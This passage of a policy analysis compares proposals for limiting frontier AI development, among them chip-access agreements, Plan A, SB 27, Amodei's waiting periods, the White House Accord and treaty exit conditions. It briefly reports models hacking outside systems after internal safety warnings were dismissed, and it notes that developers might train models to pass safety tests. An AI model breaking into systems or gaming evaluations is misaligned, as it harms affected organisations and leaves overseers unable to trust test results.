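The more practical objection is that neither government has shown any sign of wanting such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. They describe the treaty as an end goal, propose reaching it in stages, and want a text ready in case leaders change their minds. A draft takes little effort to prepare and would save time in a crisis, but it does not make a crisis or a change of mind more likely.

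### Chips as the reward for joining

Many countries want advanced chips but cannot make them, so access to chips could persuade them to accept inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions built around this incentive.

The first proposal is regulation within each country. Companies would tell their government before starting a frontier training run. As models became more capable, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get permission, as is already required for rocket launches. Owners of the largest data centres would report how customers used the chips, and auditors could visit to check the reports against the machines.

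An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and monitor whether countries applied them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would spread the benefits of the technology and guard against its misuse. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with shared tests and adding inspections only later.

Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation, and a company that broke its own country's rules could lose the right to gather large numbers of chips. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than the nuclear equivalent because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item under nuclear export controls.

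Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. They would make agreements with adversaries last.

Belfield's proposed partnership would both direct and supervise investment. In 2024, Belfield thought developers could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Reaching that scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could raise, so companies and governments would have reason to pool their money. Existing data centres could keep serving customers, but an owner who had built a site for frontier training might want payment before handing that work to a shared project.

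Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Hyperscalers did raise hundreds of billions of dollars, but without a partnership. According to Kaplan, some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than 1/2,000 as many as the run Belfield thought possible.

Belfield anticipated the problem, writing that large algorithmic improvements would make these scenarios "much less motivating". Such improvements would weaken the chip agreement less than the partnership, because developers would still want chips to run experiments and serve customers even if a single training run needed few of them.

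China is the other difficulty, because the threat of losing access has little force against a country that already cannot buy many of the best chips. Belfield proposes building the system gradually among willing countries, which may take years or decades. That pace is reasonable if dangerous AI is a long way off, but far too slow if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

### Plan A and a state law that might lead to it

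Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, rival powers would slow AI development together while continuing to add chips. Governments would monitor every large cluster, and each side could destroy the other's compute if the deal broke down. Of the strict designs, this one would hurt investors least, since companies could keep building data centres to serve customers.

Critics object mainly that the extra chips would allow a fast restart if the deal collapsed. The plan's co-author replies that governments can prepare in advance to control the chips, but those preparations would have to work when the two sides trust each other least.

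Lifland and colleagues class both Plan A and MIRI's treaty as durable slowdowns, and support California's SB 27 as a way to gain time to reach one. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research. It would also bar them from using a new model to automate that research until a set period has passed since they last changed the model. During that period, they could still test the model, sell it and use it for safety work.

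A state law of this kind does not require agreement from the US or Chinese government. It would cover several of the world's leading developers, which have their headquarters in California, but not a Chinese laboratory that does no business there.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. His September plan starts with companies admitting outside evaluators, which they can do without waiting for politicians. Democracies would then coordinate with each other, and later with authoritarian governments, though Amodei does not insist on that order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

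In November he added five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh sets out the details. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. These requirements would have covered the model behind the Medicare breach, even though OpenAI never meant to sell it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and could block an internal training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside companies, much as bank supervisors do.

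The remaining two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could also hold back any model that had passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei once considered capping the compute that companies use for capability research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas thresholds would not. Under thresholds, existing data centres could therefore keep running and companies could keep building. But investors would face a different risk, that an agency might block a model after a company had spent heavily preparing to train it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary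 decisions, which should make that risk easier to judge.

The waiting period would slow a developer by less than its full length, since staff could keep working with older models. If research ran at half speed during each 90-day wait, a developer that trained two qualifying models a year would lose 90 days a year. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would last about two years and four months. With 60-day waits, it would last about three and a half years.

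Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down a little too. Even so, Amodei wants an "extra year or two" for safety research, and at 90 days a year, the waits alone would take about four years to provide one extra year. By then, the lead in this example would be gone. To gain more time, the United States would need to block some models under the capability thresholds or persuade China to slow down.

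Amodei's plan is weakest in its approach to China. He wants Washington to cooperate with Beijing on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His position is consistent if its aim is a safer American lead, but it gives China little reason to sign an agreement, since China would be accepting limits from a rival that was also trying to hold it back.

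The plan also met a "chilly reception" in the United States outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Several rival executives backed the September essay within hours, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not, according to Parekh. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he offers the same principles to other countries, so either could adopt parts of the plan even if Congress did nothing.

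Anthropic has begun applying some of the principles to itself. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence but suggests that few investors expected serious harm from a six-week delay.

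Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise those limits only as safeguards proved effective. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. A competitor could endorse it and then decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

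### The White House Accord

The US government responded to the September calls for a slowdown with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls.

Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes checking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and making sure models do not break into other systems. An internal team should confirm that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

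The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although a company that ignored it could still get into trouble with investors or consumer-protection officials if it made false public claims about its safeguards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives a good reason to doubt that internal controls are enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to catch such failures, but they could do so only if the auditor had enough access and the board was willing to overrule the executives.

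Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair. Regular outside audits would be an improvement at any company that lacks them and could give legislators evidence about which controls work.

The Accord does not restrict investment. It sets no limit on compute, training or the speed of development, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest spenders, did not sign it. In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. No foreign government or company signed the Accord, so it is not an international agreement, though other countries could copy its audits.

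### Networks and outside pressure

Writing for Brookings, Kerry and colleagues propose overlapping networks that would not regulate data centres or spending. The networks would therefore need little from the companies or governments that invest most, but they also would not restrain a government that wanted to race to develop AI. Kerry and colleagues do not expect Washington and Beijing to agree on much anyway.

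Martin and Kelly's model, published on the website Just Security, is more ambitious because it includes audited limits on frontier development. Like the stricter treaties, it therefore faces the difficulty of confirming what a rival's chips are computing.

The rules against money laundering show how a network can put pressure on countries that have not signed an agreement. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 without a treaty. Its members review one another's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a financial reason to strengthen the controls.

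A similar body for AI could publish a list of countries or developers that refuse audits or fail to report incidents. Much of the AI boom now relies on borrowed money, so lenders and insurers could put pressure on those listed by charging them more. This might work well on a country trying to attract data centres. It would work much less well on the United States, whose banks and investors supply a large part of the money, or on China, whose state-dominated banks could ignore the list.

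### How an agreement would end

A limit on AI also needs a way to end. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. Finke therefore asks what would be a good condition for relaxing a limit on training.

The condition should be accurate, meaning that states meet it only when the danger has fallen. It should also be easy to verify, leave states enough control over their own affairs, and resemble what has worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. Everyone can agree that a date has passed, but that doesn't show that AI is safe. "Researchers have solved alignment" is a more accurate condition, but governments could argue for years about whether it has been met. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty,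 verifiability and precedent.

One option is a treaty with no provision for ending it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave such a treaty unless every party consents or the right to leave is implicit in it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks the most likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But few governments would commit indefinitely when their assessment of the danger could change within a year.

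Another option is to let states withdraw after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this, but countries still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was legitimate. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI, which is less than most treaties in a sample of 86 require.

A council of experts could also decide when to relax the limit. It might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and end the agreement if it no longer reduced the risk. But states might reject the council's conclusion because they worried more about unemployment than extinction or were more willing to take risks. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that an AI system meets certain safety requirements. These questions would be easier to settle but might leave out dangers that nobody had thought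 of.

Heavy investment makes any of these conditions easier to corrupt. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy a condition whether or not they had dealt with the danger behind it. If the condition were a set of tests, they could train their models to pass. Others might try to keep the limit after it had served its purpose, for example because they earned well from their existing models and did not want rivals to train better ones.

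Investors would care about the ending because chips lose value while they wait. Suppose a limit will certainly last three years. The owner of servers that last six years knows that half of their life will remain when it ends. Now suppose that the limit has a one-in-three chance of ending at the close of each year. The average wait is still three years, but the chance that the limit outlasts the servers is

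$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6\approx 9\%$$

A lender would charge more for that risk, or lend only against the income from existing customers. So investors would probably care more than Finke does about whether a condition is easy to verify, because they can plan around a clear rule even if it is a poor measure of danger.

States have a similar interest in predictability. A government gives up less by accepting a temporary limit than a permanent one, and it wants to know that its rival will not decide alone when the limit ends. But a fixed end date encourages companies to stockpile chips for the restart. As a compromise, Finke proposes a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Members would know how long their initial commitment lasted, but they would have to sign before knowing what would follow.

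The other proposals differ in how long their restrictions would last. MIRI's ban would last until experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. Belfield describes a permanent system, like the one for nuclear energy, in which approved training continues. Amodei's waiting period would last a set number of days for each model, and his capability thresholds would stop blocking a model once its safeguards were adequate for its capabilities. His approach gives companies the clearest way to resume work, as long as the agency can measure safety well enough to know when to allow it.

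### Whose consent each design needs

| Proposal | What it limits | Who starts | Who checks | Response to a violation | Existing data centres and new spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | The United States and China | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions and suppression of dangerous projects | Sites stay open for existing models; little need for new training sites |
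| Belfield | Frontier training without approval | The United States and its allies | National regulators and an international agency | Loss of access to advanced chips | Sites report their use; frontier training moves to a shared project |
| Plan A | The pace of AI development | Rival powers | Governments monitoring large clusters | Destruction of the violator's compute | Sites stay open and companies keep adding chips |
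| Amodei | Models without matching safeguards, and their early use in AI research | American companies, then democracies | Evaluators inside companies and government testers | A block on training or release | No direct limit |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | Six American companies | Internal teams and outside auditors | No legal penalty | No limit |

MIRI's treaty and Plan A cannot start without the consent of the United States and China, the two governments with the most to give up. Supporters can prepare the details beforehand. If the two governments agreed, these plans would restrain both sides of the race at once.

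Belfield's and Amodei's proposals could both start without China, but they need the US government. Belfield's needs it to control chip exports and lead the partnership, while Amodei's needs it to enforce limits on American companies and help them coordinate lawfully. Neither proposal gives the companies a formal veto, although they could lobby against either one. SB 27 requires neither China nor the federal government, but it covers only developers within California's jurisdiction. The Accord needs only the companies' consent, which helps explain why they could sign it within three weeks of Amodei's call.

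Starting without China makes a limit easier to adopt but harder to maintain, because each month of American restraint shrinks the country's lead. Congress could address this by writing an exit condition into a domestic law, such as suspending the waiting period if an independent body found that a foreign developer had come within three months of the American frontier. Such a clause would reassure people who fear losing to China, but it would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress and would lift the limit just when the race was closest.
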